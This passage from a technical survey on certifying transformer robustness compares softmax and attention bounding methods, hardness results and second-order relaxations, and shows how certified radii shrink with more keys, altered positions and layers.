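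The experiments compared GaLileo with CROWN-BaF on ten correctly classified sentences per model, with one word perturbed at a time. The radii below are for the $\ell_2$ norm. The ratios cover four model widths from 128 to 512:

| Dataset, layers | CROWN-BaF, width 128 | GaLileo, width 128 | Ratio across widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 1.03–1.07 |
| SST, 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.17–1.34 |
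| SST, 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 1.17–1.27 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 1.13–1.32 |
| Yelp, 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 1.45–2.22 |

Running times were about the same. Zhang and colleagues report radii up to 3.24 times those of CROWN-BaF, but the largest ratio they list for an individual model is 2.91, in the $\ell_1$ norm on a six-layer Yelp classifier.

They also perturbed several words at once, choosing those with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST model, the average $\ell_2$ radius fell from 0.149 for two words to 0.073 for three and 0.047 for five.

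A zonotope version of GaLileo had mixed results against DeepT on Yelp. Its $\ell_2$ radius was 11% larger with three layers, 11% smaller with six and 2.7 times as large with twelve, in about half the time. This version loses some of GaLileo's precision because a zonotope needs parallel planes.

If the code uses the printed formulas, some of these radii may not be valid certificates, and part of the improvement could come from the error. The code may use corrected formulas, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that the original code is not publicly available. Even if the radii are valid, the better softmax planes raise the radius on the six-layer Yelp model only from 0.0056 to 0.0081, while DeepT reaches 0.088. The softmax therefore accounts for little of CROWN-BaF's disadvantage at that depth.

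### The exact minimum over a score box

All of these methods bound each weight first and combine the bounds later. Vertex-Softmax, by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, starts from the combination that the verifier needs. Given a coefficient $c_j$ for each key and a score box with $\ell_j \le s_j \le u_j$, it computes the exact minimum of

$$F(s) = \sum_j c_j a_j = \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

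For $K$ keys, this minimum is always at one of $K+1$ corners of the box. To see why, write $y_j = e^{s_j}$, so that $y_j$ ranges from $L_j = e^{\ell_j}$ to $U_j = e^{u_j}$. Let $\rho$ be the smallest value of $F$ on the box and $y^*$ a point where $F$ equals $\rho$. Everywhere else $F$ is at least $\rho$. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

$$\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\,y_j \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } y \text{ in the box},$$

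with equality at $y^*$. So $y^*$ also minimises this linear expression. Each term contains only one $y_j$, which makes the solution easy to find. If $c_j < \rho$, then $y_j^*$ must be $U_j$, and if $c_j > \rho$, it must be $L_j$. If $c_j = \rho$, the term is zero for any $y_j$, so we can pick $U_j$.

Now sort the keys so that $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_K$. The first $m$ keys then have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, for some $m$ between 0 and $K$. We don't know $\rho$ in advance, but we can try every $m$ and take the smallest of

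$$\tau_m = \frac{c_1U_1 + \dots + c_mU_m + c_{m+1}L_{m+1} + \dots + c_KL_K}{U_1 + \dots + U_m + L_{m+1} + \dots + L_K}.$$

After sorting, running totals give all these values in one pass, so the computation takes $O(K \log K)$ steps. With 16 keys, it checks 17 corners instead of 65,536.

For the coefficients $(-1, 0, 2)$ in the running example, the candidates are:

| $m$ | Scores | $\tau_m$ |
|---|---|---|
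| 0 | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.333 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | −0.152 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.112 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.333 |

The exact minimum is $-0.152$, but intervals and the sum-to-one rule give a lower bound of $-0.265$. This looser bound combines a first weight of 0.576 with a third weight of 0.155. No scores in the box produce both, because the first weight reaches 0.576 only if the second score is $-0.5$, and the third reaches 0.155 only if the second score is $0.5$. The rule still allows the combination because weights of 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155 sum to one.

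No sound method can prove a lower bound above $-0.152$ from the coefficients and the score box alone. The scores $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ lie in the box and give $-0.152$, so a higher bound such as $-0.14$ would be false for any network that can produce them. The method has no information to rule out such a network. A tighter bound requires more information, such as which scores can occur together or how the scores and the values vary jointly.

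### Comparison with tuned slopes and branch and bound

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the solver into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. It uses CROWN to find the score boxes and a lower bound on each value's contribution to the margin. Using these lower bounds as the coefficients is sound because weights are never negative, so lowering a coefficient cannot raise the sum. The verifier solves each attention row exactly and adds up the results.

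On 600 random problems with four keys, the average certified margin was $-0.202$ with the exact solver, $-0.216$ with the paper's own reimplementation of GaLileo, and $-0.270$ with the log-sum-exp bounds. The exact solver stayed ahead on longer sequences and also raised the certified rates of small image classifiers.

They also compared it with two methods that spend far more computation. The first, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes of CROWN's bounding lines by gradient descent for each input. The other is a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits the problem into smaller cases and had up to 600 seconds per input. The table lists certified shares for small attention blocks:

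| Model and ε | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, width 16, ε = 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 keys, width 32, ε = 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| With residual connection, ε = 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |
| With residual connection, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 6.7% | – | 16.3% |

Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per input, α-CROWN 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound 268 to 395 seconds on average. On two easier models, with four and six keys at ε = 0.03, Vertex-CROWN and α-CROWN certified almost the same share of inputs.

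The first two rows cover only 24 inputs each. In the second row, Vertex-CROWN certified every input that α-CROWN did, plus six more. Branch and bound proved seven of the 24, left 15 undecided, and ended in errors on the other two. Further splitting can tighten its bounds, so its low share reflects the time limit.

In the third row, α-CROWN certified more inputs than an exact solver. This is consistent with the optimality result, which applies only to methods limited to the score box. α-CROWN's linear functions refer back to earlier neurons, so they retain some of the connections between scores that a box discards. On the residual block at ε = 0.03, retaining these connections helped more than an exact softmax. At ε = 0.05 the exact solver certified more inputs, probably because the score ranges were wider and the linear approximation of the softmax was much worse.

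### Polynomials in the noise terms

A zonotope can express only linear connections between scores. Suppose a score is $0.5e_1$. Its exponential is a curve in $e_1$, so a zonotope encloses it between two parallel lines and adds a new noise term of size 0.064. The new term is independent of $e_1$, even though $e_1$ fully determines the exponential.

A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of noise terms, such as $e_1^2$ and $e_1e_2$. It could write the exponential as

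$$1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.125e_1^2 + \text{error}.$$

The error is now below 0.024, and the rest still depends on $e_1$, so it can cancel against other expressions that contain $e_1$. A better choice of quadratic reduces the error to less than 0.006.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, apply this to the softmax through log-sum-exp. They describe this as the first sound polynomial treatment of the function. The polynomial above is a Taylor expansion, which is accurate near one point. They use Chebyshev expansions instead, which spread the error over the whole range.

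The difference between Taylor and Chebyshev expansions matters most for wide input ranges. The sigmoid, which is a softmax with two keys, is smooth for all real inputs but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers $\pm\pi i$, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Beyond that interval, a higher degree makes the bound worse. A Chebyshev expansion has no such limit, although wider ranges need a higher degree. In one softmax test, a Chebyshev expansion of degree 1 certified a radius for which the Taylor method needed degree 8.

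Their experiments cover control systems and ordinary classifiers, up to an MNIST digit classifier under changes in brightness and contrast. In a transformer, the number of terms would be a serious obstacle, because the thousands of noise terms from one attention layer have millions of pairwise products. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes on transformer encoders, but its main synthetic model has only two layers, four tokens and 1,218 parameters. The paper conservatively treats the softmax's error terms as independent noise, then tightens their bounds at selected points with additional constraints.

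## How close can an attention bound come to the true worst case?

An exact softmax bound over a score box can still be far from the true worst case, because the box ignores how scores and values vary together. None of the verifiers described so far has a guarantee on the size of this gap. Ataei gives such a guarantee for a single attention head and proves limits that apply to every fast method.

### One head, read in one direction

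The head's weights are fixed, and each token $z_j$ can move within a set, for instance a ball of radius $\rho$ around its clean value. A vector $c$ picks the direction of interest. If $h_j$ is the value of token $j$ along $c$, the head's output in that direction and its worst case are

$$\varphi(z) = \sum_j a_j(z)\,h_j(z_j), \qquad p^* = \max_z \varphi(z).$$

For example, $c$ can be the difference between GPT-2's output vectors for two candidate next words. Then $\varphi$ is the head's direct contribution to the margin between the two words, if the scale of the final layer normalisation stays fixed. A verifier computes an upper bound $r \ge p^*$, and the gap is $r - p^*$.

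As the ball's radius $\rho$ shrinks, the output moves less, roughly in proportion to $\rho$. A bound is accurate to first order if its gap from the true worst case shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, and to second order if the gap shrinks like $\rho^2$. Suppose the output can move by $\rho$ and two bounds have gaps of $0.2\rho$ and $2\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.1$, both gaps are 20% of the movement. At $\rho = 0.01$, the first is still 20%, but the second is 2%.

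The distinction between first-order and second-order bounds comes from global optimisation. According to *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017), branch and bound needs second-order bounds to be efficient, because otherwise many subproblems can accumulate near the optimum. The four planes around a product are accurate to second order, since their slack is the product of the two half-widths. Interval bounds on attention as a whole are only first-order. Nobody had established an order for linear bound propagation or zonotopes.

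### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Ataei's proof that attention is NP-hard to verify uses two tokens in boxes, one of them the query. It turns the maximum cut problem into an attention head. Maximum cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

In a slightly simplified version, the key has a coordinate $x_v$ for each vertex $v$, and the query has a coordinate $u_{vw}$ for each edge between vertices $v$ and $w$. All coordinates range over $[-1,1]$. The weights of the head are chosen so that, for a graph with $m$ edges, the score is

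$$s = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{\text{edges } vw} u_{vw}\,(x_v - x_w).$$

This expression is linear in each coordinate separately, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the boxes, where each $x_v$ is 1 or $-1$. The signs divide the vertices into two groups. An edge between the groups can add 2 to the sum, and an edge within a group adds nothing. The largest score is therefore the largest share of edges that any division can cut.

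The key has value 1, and the query's own token has score 0 and value 0, so the output is $\sigma(s)$. A division of a triangle's vertices, for example, can cut at most two of the three edges, so the worst case is $\sigma(2/3) \approx 0.661$. An algorithm that computed $p^*$ quickly for every head would also solve maximum cut quickly for every graph.

Even approximating the worst case well is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range for every head of this kind whose score can move over a range of 1.12 to 2. Such an algorithm could be used to estimate maximum cuts to an accuracy that is NP-hard to achieve.

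The constant 1/200 can now be raised to more than 1/10. Ataei mentions a stronger result, which depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, that no polynomial-time method can estimate the largest score within a factor of 1.676. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, with a certificate in the proof checker Lean. Putting the factor of 1.676 into Ataei's argument gives the higher constant.

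These results are about the hardest heads, and trained heads may be easier. The results also depend on boxes, whose corners encode the two groups of vertices. If the two tokens instead move in balls around zero and the values are fixed, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more keys or varying values.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) show in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that, for a class of whole transformer encoders common in theoretical work, no algorithm can always decide whether an encoder accepts at least one input. With fixed-width arithmetic, the problem is decidable but still very hard.

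### A fixed query makes it easy

If the query can't move, each score depends on only one token, and Ataei can compute the exact worst case. The output is a ratio of two sums, so we can ask whether it can exceed some number $\beta$:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} > \beta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \beta) > 0.$$

Each term on the right contains a single token, so the verifier can maximise the terms one at a time and add the results. The total, $H(\beta)$, falls steadily as $\beta$ rises and is zero exactly at $\beta = p^*$, so bisection can find $p^*$.

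Take a head with two keys. The first has score $0.5t$ and value $1-2t$, where $t$ can range over $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The second is the fixed query's own token, with score 0 and value 0. (Ataei's version subtracts 1 from both values, which only shifts the output.) For every $\beta$ tried here, $t = -0.1$ maximises the first term, so

$$H(\beta) = e^{-0.05}(1.2 - \beta) - \beta.$$

At $\beta = 0.55$ this is 0.068, so some input pushes the output above 0.55. At $\beta = 0.6$ it is $-0.029$, so no input reaches 0.6. It is zero at $\beta = 0.585$, which is therefore the maximum output.

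The method also returns an input that attains the worst case, so it gives an exact attack as well as an exact bound. A token's possible pairs of score and value form a polygon if the token moves in a box, and an ellipse if it moves in an ellipsoid. The best pair is easy to find on either shape. On GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), the computation took a median of 0.13 seconds per case.

The worst case is also easy to find when each word can be replaced only by words from a fixed list, even if the query word can change too. The verifier solves one root-finding problem for each candidate query word. With 20 tokens and five options for each, it covers about 95 trillion combinations by solving five such problems. In a real network this works directly only in the first layer, because in later layers each token's representation depends on the whole sentence and no longer has its own short list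 of options.

### Scores and values that move together

In the two-key example, a verifier also loses precision if it treats scores and values separately. The first key's weight ranges from 0.4875 to 0.5125, and its value from 0.8 to 1.2. Multiplying the two upper limits gives a bound of 0.615, whereas the true worst case is 0.585. The bound pairs the highest value with the highest weight, but the value is highest at $t = -0.1$, where the weight is lowest.

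For a general radius $\rho$ and a score of $\lambda t$, the gap is

$$(1+2\rho)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\rho}{2}\right),$$

which gives 0.030 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$. That is 17% of the output's range. If the radius is ten times smaller, the gap is still 15% of the range, and it never falls below a seventh. It is therefore a first-order gap.

No sound bound that uses only the range of each score and the range of each value can avoid this gap, and that includes the exact optimum over a score box. A second head could have a score and a value that depend on two separate coordinates, each with the same range as $t$. The score and value ranges would stay the same, but the highest weight and the highest value could now occur together, so the true worst case would be 0.615. A sound method that uses only the ranges has the same information about both heads, so it has to return at least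 0.615 for both.

Ataei constructs a fast bound that gives each key its highest possible value, then shifts as much attention to the keys with the highest values as the score ranges allow. Once the ranges are known, computing the bound takes 1.4 seconds for a million keys. The gap between the bound and the true worst case is at most the width of the widest score range times half the spread of the values, regardless of the number of keys. The gap becomes tiny if one key is certain to dominate the others, but that was true in only two of the 6,480 GPT-2 cases Ataei checked.

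### A matrix of products

To reach second order, the verifier has to keep track of which weights and values occur together. Ataei collects the token perturbations and the attention weights in one vector $\xi$ and adds a matrix $Y$ whose entries stand for the products of its coordinates. The scores and the output are then linear in $\xi$ and $Y$. For a real input $Y$ equals $\xi\xi^\top$, but that equation is not convex. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker condition that

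$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \\ \xi & Y \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, which means that $Y - \xi\xi^\top$ could be a covariance matrix. Optimisers can handle this condition efficiently.

The covariance condition limits how far an entry of $Y$ can differ from the true product. A covariance is at most the product of two standard deviations. Another constraint limits a weight's standard deviation to half the width of its range, and a perturbation's standard deviation is at most $\rho$. The weight's range shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, so the error in the product of the weight and the perturbation is of order $\rho^2$. When Ataei weakened the constraint on the weights, the gaps on synthetic heads shrank only slightly faster than $\rho$.

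The relaxation represents the softmax using $t_j = \log a_j$, as the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues do. The condition $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ describes a convex set called an exponential cone, which some solvers accept without approximation. For the opposite condition, $a_j \le e^{t_j}$, the relaxation replaces the exponential with the same chord as those bounds. If $t_j$ has a range of width $w$, the chord is too high by at most $w^2/8$ times the largest weight. In the two-key example, this limit is 0.00016.

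When a relaxation gives a key too much weight, this slack raises the bound only if the key's value is above the average that the head would output. When Ataei weighted each key's slack by the key's value, the correlation between the total slack and the measured gap on GPT-2 rose from 0.76 to 0.91.

Ataei proves that the gap of the whole relaxation shrinks like $\rho^2$. On the two-key example, the relaxation finds the exact worst case, up to the solver's precision. If the first key instead moves in a disc, with its score on one axis and its value on the other, a gap of about $0.01\rho^2$ remains, or 0.0001 at $\rho = 0.1$. The relaxation therefore cannot guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than $\rho^2$.

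This method needs far more computation than bound propagation. For one GPT-2 head at one position, it took a median of 22 seconds with 5 keys, 115 seconds with 9 and 382 seconds with 13. At 382 seconds per head, bounding all 144 heads at one position would take about 15 hours. Ataei describes a sparser version that grows only linearly with the number of keys and keeps the second-order guarantee, but has not measured how much precision it loses.

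Solvers also return approximate answers, which can be slightly too low to be valid bounds. In a preliminary run, this happened in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore recomputes each bound in a way that is valid for any approximate solution. The recomputation includes a generous allowance for rounding, but this does not amount to a fully rigorous proof.

### One joint maximum or many separate ones

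Linear bound propagation encloses one operation at a time, and Ataei shows how this can loosen the bound. Let a perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ lie in a disc of radius $\rho$, and let the network compute $\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$. The true maximum is $\rho^2$. A verifier that bounds each square separately needs a line that stays on or above $\delta_1^2$ over the whole interval $[-\rho, \rho]$. The line must be at least $\rho^2$ at both ends, so it is also at least $\rho^2$ at the midpoint. The same holds for $\delta_2^2$. At the clean input, where $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0$, the two lines therefore sum to at least $2\rho^2$, twice the true maximum.

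With 768 coordinates, the bound is 768 times too high. The moment relaxation avoids this because it limits the sum of all the squares to $\rho^2$. A similar overestimate occurs in layer normalisation, which computes a variance from 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small. Bounding each coordinate separately overestimates the second-order part of that variance by a factor of 767.

In general, these verifiers add up the operations' separate maxima, while the true second-order effect is one joint maximum. Tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, can't remove the resulting excess in a single layer of operations. In deeper networks, it can't remove the leading part of the excess, as long as the slopes approach the true derivatives as the ball shrinks. The result covers linear bounds with any choice of slopes, but Ataei does not extend it to zonotopes.

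Salman, Yang and colleagues found a related limit for ReLU networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that a broad family of convex relaxations can give. These bounds were not much closer to the results of attacks than existing verifiers' bounds were.

### Tests on GPT-2

Ataei tested the theory on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short prompts. Each token vector that a head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length. $c$ was the direction of the head's output on the clean prompt. The comparison used CROWN and α-CROWN from the auto_LiRPA library, which already includes the convex softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues.

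Ataei could measure the gaps against the exact worst case when the query was fixed. When the query varied, Ataei measured them against the worst input that a search found, so the true gaps may be slightly smaller. The table gives median gaps as a percentage of the output's range, for heads with five keys. "Ranges only" is the fast first-order bound.

| Query | Radius (share of token length) | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ranges only | Moment relaxation |
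|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6 | 52.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 1% | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The moment relaxation was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 cases. Its median advantage was about fourfold with a fixed query and grew from 7-fold to 22-fold with a varying one. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps changed the median ratio by less than 0.1%, in line with the theory. But the relaxation took 10 to 22 seconds per case, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.7 for α-CROWN.

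With a fixed query, CROWN's gap also shrank roughly like $\rho^2$, so on these heads CROWN and the moment relaxation have gaps of the same order in $\rho$ but different sizes. With a varying query and larger radii, CROWN did worse than the bound that uses only ranges. A verifier could compute both bounds and keep the lower one.

The second-order guarantee is informative only for very small perturbations, below about 0.4% of a token's length, because small changes in the tokens change GPT-2's scores a lot. At 1%, the relaxation came within a tenth of the output's range in only 37% of cases with a varying query, across heads with 5, 9 and 13 keys. Splitting the score ranges into smaller cases, with 24 solves per head, reduced the median gap at a radius of 1% from 8.7% to 2.0% on one prompt with five keys.

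A last experiment tested the sum-of-maxima result on whole GPT-2 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Ataei perturbed one token at a block's input and subtracted the linear part of the response, leaving only the curved part. The theory predicted that bounding one operation at a time would overestimate this part by a median factor of 140. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times higher than predicted. Most of the excess came from the feed-forward activation function and the products of weights and values. The bound on the complete response is probably too high by a smaller factor, because the linear part dominates when the ball is small.

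None of these results certifies GPT-2 end to end. The single-head tests place separate balls around each head's normalised inputs, but nothing proves that a given change to the prompt keeps a later head's inputs inside those balls. The balls also let the tokens move independently, although in a real network all of a later head's inputs depend on the same change.

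## How fast do bounds loosen with longer sequences and more layers?

Bounds can loosen because each query attends to more keys, because an adversary may alter more positions, or because the network has more layers. Longer inputs and larger models often change all three together, but their effects differ greatly. In the published measurements, adding keys loosens the bounds only slightly, while letting the adversary alter a second position roughly halves the certified radius. Each additional layer divides the radius by between about 1.2 and several hundred, depending on the verifier.

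### More keys per query

Suppose half of the keys have value 1 and the other half have value 0, and each score can lie anywhere in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The attention output is largest when the keys with value 1 have the highest score and the others have the lowest:

$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1}+e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.55.$$

This maximum is the same for 4 keys and for 4,000, because the output is a weighted average. A verifier that bounds each weight separately gives a looser upper bound, but that bound doesn't grow indefinitely. It is 0.579 with 4 keys and 0.610 with 128. The slack from multiplying weights by values would grow with the number of keys if every weight kept the same range, but weights that sum to one usually get smaller as keys are added, and so do their ranges. Ataei's bound for a single head likewise has a gap that doesn't depend on the number of keys.

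Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured the effect on random problems with a single attention row at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, with 600 problems for each number of keys. They used their exact softmax solver and compared its lower bound on the margin with the lowest margin that an attack found:

| Keys | Certified share | Average lower bound | Average margin under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0% | −0.202 | 0.254 | 0.456 |
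| 8 | 5.3% | −0.337 | 0.161 | 0.497 |
| 16 | 0.7% | −0.428 | 0.093 | 0.521 |
| 32 | 0% | −0.466 | 0.066 | 0.532 |
| 64 | 0% | −0.509 | 0.031 | 0.541 |
| 128 | 0% | −0.532 | 0.011 | 0.543 |

The certified share drops to zero as the number of keys grows 32-fold, mostly because the problems themselves become harder to certify. The gap grows by only 19%, and about three quarters of the fall in the lower bound comes from smaller margins under attack. With the log-sum-exp bounds, the gap grows a little faster, from 0.525 to 0.677.

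A longer sequence also has more queries, and adding up their separate worst cases loosens the bound if no single input produces all of them. In a tiny example with two queries, this accounted for 0.151 of a total gap of 0.379. The example is too small to show how the loss grows with length. More tokens don't always mean fewer certificates, though. On trained image classifiers that distinguish two digits, the exact solver at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ certified 92.5% of correctly classified images cut into 49 patches and 77.8% of those cut into 16. The models were trained separately and use different patch sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

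### More altered positions

Once a verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin, an adversary who can move $t$ word vectors by up to $\varepsilon$ each can lower it by

$$\varepsilon\,\big(\|\lambda_1\|_q + \dots + \|\lambda_t\|_q\big),$$

where $\lambda_k$ holds the coefficients for the $k$-th altered word. If two words matter equally, altering both halves the radius. This would happen even in a perfectly linear network with exact bounds, because the adversary has twice as much to work with.

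Shi and colleagues found roughly this factor. The average certified $\ell_2$ radii were:

| Layers | Yelp: one word / two words | SST: one word / two words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 / 0.290 | 0.454 / 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.149 / 0.078 | 0.315 / 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.072 / 0.035 | 0.173 / 0.083 |

The comparison is approximate because the sentences had up to 32 words in the one-word test and up to 16 in the two-word test. There is also no upper limit to compare with, since trying every pair of vocabulary words takes too long.

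As more words are altered, the radius seems to fall faster than this rule predicts. In the GaLileo experiments, it was 0.149 for two words and 0.047 for five, whereas the rule gives 0.060 for five. The experimenters added the most sensitive words first, which should have made the decline slower than the rule predicts. The extra decline therefore probably comes from the nonlinear parts of the network or from looseness in their bounds.

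Depth turns one altered position into many, because every other position attends to the altered word and mixes its value into its own output. In a sentence of 32 words, only one of the 1,024 scores in the first layer multiplies a varying query by a varying key. In the second layer, all 1,024 do. Similarly, the number of varying weights that multiply a varying value rises from 32 to 1,024 per head. (In a decoder such as GPT-2, only the altered position and later ones are affected.)

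Huang and colleagues conclude that their method can handle cases where all positions vary. That is true of the intermediate layers, but an adversary who can alter every word independently is much stronger than one who can alter a single word. If only one word changes, all the variation in later layers comes from that word's vector, and linear bounds and zonotopes can use this to cancel terms.

### Slow growth, then an explosion

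A simple model explains why the same verifier can work well at one radius and fail completely at a slightly larger one. Let $w_l$ be the typical width of the bounds after layer $l$, and suppose that

$$w_{l+1} = a\,w_l + b\,w_l^2.$$

The linear term covers affine maps and the slopes of curved functions. Part of it is real variation in the neurons' values rather than looseness in the bounds. The quadratic term covers errors that grow with the square of the width, such as the slack in a product of two varying quantities.

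If $a$ is less than 1, there is a sharp threshold at $w = (1-a)/b$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the threshold is 0.5:

| Layer | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 8.86 |

Two layers later, the second column would reach about 6,900.

If $a$ is 1 or more, the width grows from any starting point, so the threshold depends on depth. For $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the recursion has an exact solution:

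$$1 + w_L = (1+w_0)^{2^L}.$$

Suppose the bounds are useful as long as the final width is at most 1. The largest starting width allowed is then 0.41 for one layer, 0.19 for two, 0.09 for three, 0.011 for six and 0.00017 for twelve. This limit roughly halves with each added layer. With six layers, a starting width ten times the limit gives a final width of about 750.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports widths that follow this pattern. On a two-layer synthetic transformer, an ordinary polynomial zonotope had an average output width of 0.88 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 7.6 at 0.02, 127.5 at 0.05 and 2,767 at 0.1. A tenfold increase in the radius made the bounds about 3,100 times wider. In a separate trace at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first attention layer widened the bounds from 0.10 to 0.78 and the second from 0.29 to 6.64. The second layer's input was 2.9 times as wide as the first's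 and its output 8.5 times as wide, close to the 8.4 that a purely quadratic rule would predict. The two layers have different weights, so this comparison is only an illustration.

### Certified radii by depth

The most direct evidence on depth in trained models comes from Shi and colleagues. They trained classifiers with one, two and three layers, each with four heads, a hidden size of 256 and a feed-forward size of 512. They altered each position in turn and averaged the radii over ten test sentences per model. The results for the $\ell_2$ norm were:

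| Dataset, layers | Closest word that flips the label | CROWN-BaF | Share of that distance | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Yelp, 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Yelp, 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ |
| SST, 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| SST, 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ |
| SST, 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 29% | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ |

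Accuracy and the distance to the closest word that flips the prediction hardly change with depth. The radii therefore probably fall more because the bounds loosen than because the models get weaker. But the word search tests only actual words, and deeper models may have more vulnerable points between them, so some of the decline may reflect a real loss of robustness.

The spread from one position to all positions can't fully explain the drops. If it were the main cause, the largest drop should come between one layer and two. This happens on Yelp, where the factors are 3.2 and then 2.1, but not on SST, where they are 1.4 and then 1.8.

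Other verifiers lose precision at very different rates. The next table combines these results with the fixed-plane radii from Huang and colleagues and the measurements from the GaLileo paper. The last column gives the average factor by which the $\ell_2$ radius shrinks with each added layer.

| Verifier and dataset | Layers | Radius | Factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Yelp | 1 → 3 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ → $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 660 |
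| CROWN-BaF, Yelp | 1 → 3 | 0.483 → 0.072 | 2.6 |
| CROWN-BaF, SST | 1 → 3 | 0.454 → 0.173 | 1.6 |
| Fixed planes, probably fully backward, Yelp | 1 → 3 | 0.307 → 0.130 | 1.5 |
| CROWN-BaF, Yelp, width 128 | 3 → 6 | 0.137 → 0.0056 | 2.9 |
| DeepT, Yelp, width 128 | 3 → 6 | 0.194 → 0.088 | 1.3 |
| DeepT, Yelp, width 128 | 6 → 12 | 0.088 → 0.025 | 1.2 |

The models and test sentences differ between groups, so small differences mean little. But the large difference between DeepT and CROWN-BaF was measured on models of the same size. It probably arises because errors in a zonotope can still cancel in later layers.

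Huang and colleagues also compared interval widths from tuned and fixed planes at the two sets of products in each attention layer of a three-layer network. They set the $\ell_2$ radius to 0.3, above the average radius they could certify, and tuned the planes to make the intervals as narrow as possible. The advantage over fixed planes grew towards the later layers. This fits the recursion, since a narrower interval in one layer reduces the errors in all later layers. However, they give the widths only relative to those from fixed planes, so the experiment doesn't show how fast either set of bounds widens.

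### Residual connections and layer normalisation

A residual connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output $f(x)$. Interval arithmetic loses precision in this sum because it treats $x$ and $f(x)$ as independent. If $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and $f(x) = -0.5x$, the sum lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, but interval arithmetic gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$. In the recursion, $a$ is therefore at least 1 for intervals. Linear bounds and zonotopes perform the addition exactly and can cancel the shared part, but they still pass on all the errors in $x$ and add new ones from $f(x)$. The depth experiments did not vary the residual connections, so we don't know how much of the measured loss those connections cause.

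Layer normalisation can loosen bounds much more because it divides by a standard deviation, whose lower bound can be close to zero. Suppose four coordinates differ from their mean by $1, -1, 1$ and $-1$, so the standard deviation is 1. If each difference can move by 0.5, its square is at least 0.25, so the standard deviation is at least 0.5. Interval arithmetic then bounds the size of each normalised coordinate by $1.5/0.5 = 3$. If each difference can move by 1, its range includes zero. Only the small constant $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}} = 10^{-5}$ then keeps the lower bound on the standard deviation above zero, at $\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 0.003$, and the bound on each normalised coordinate rises to $2/\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 630$.

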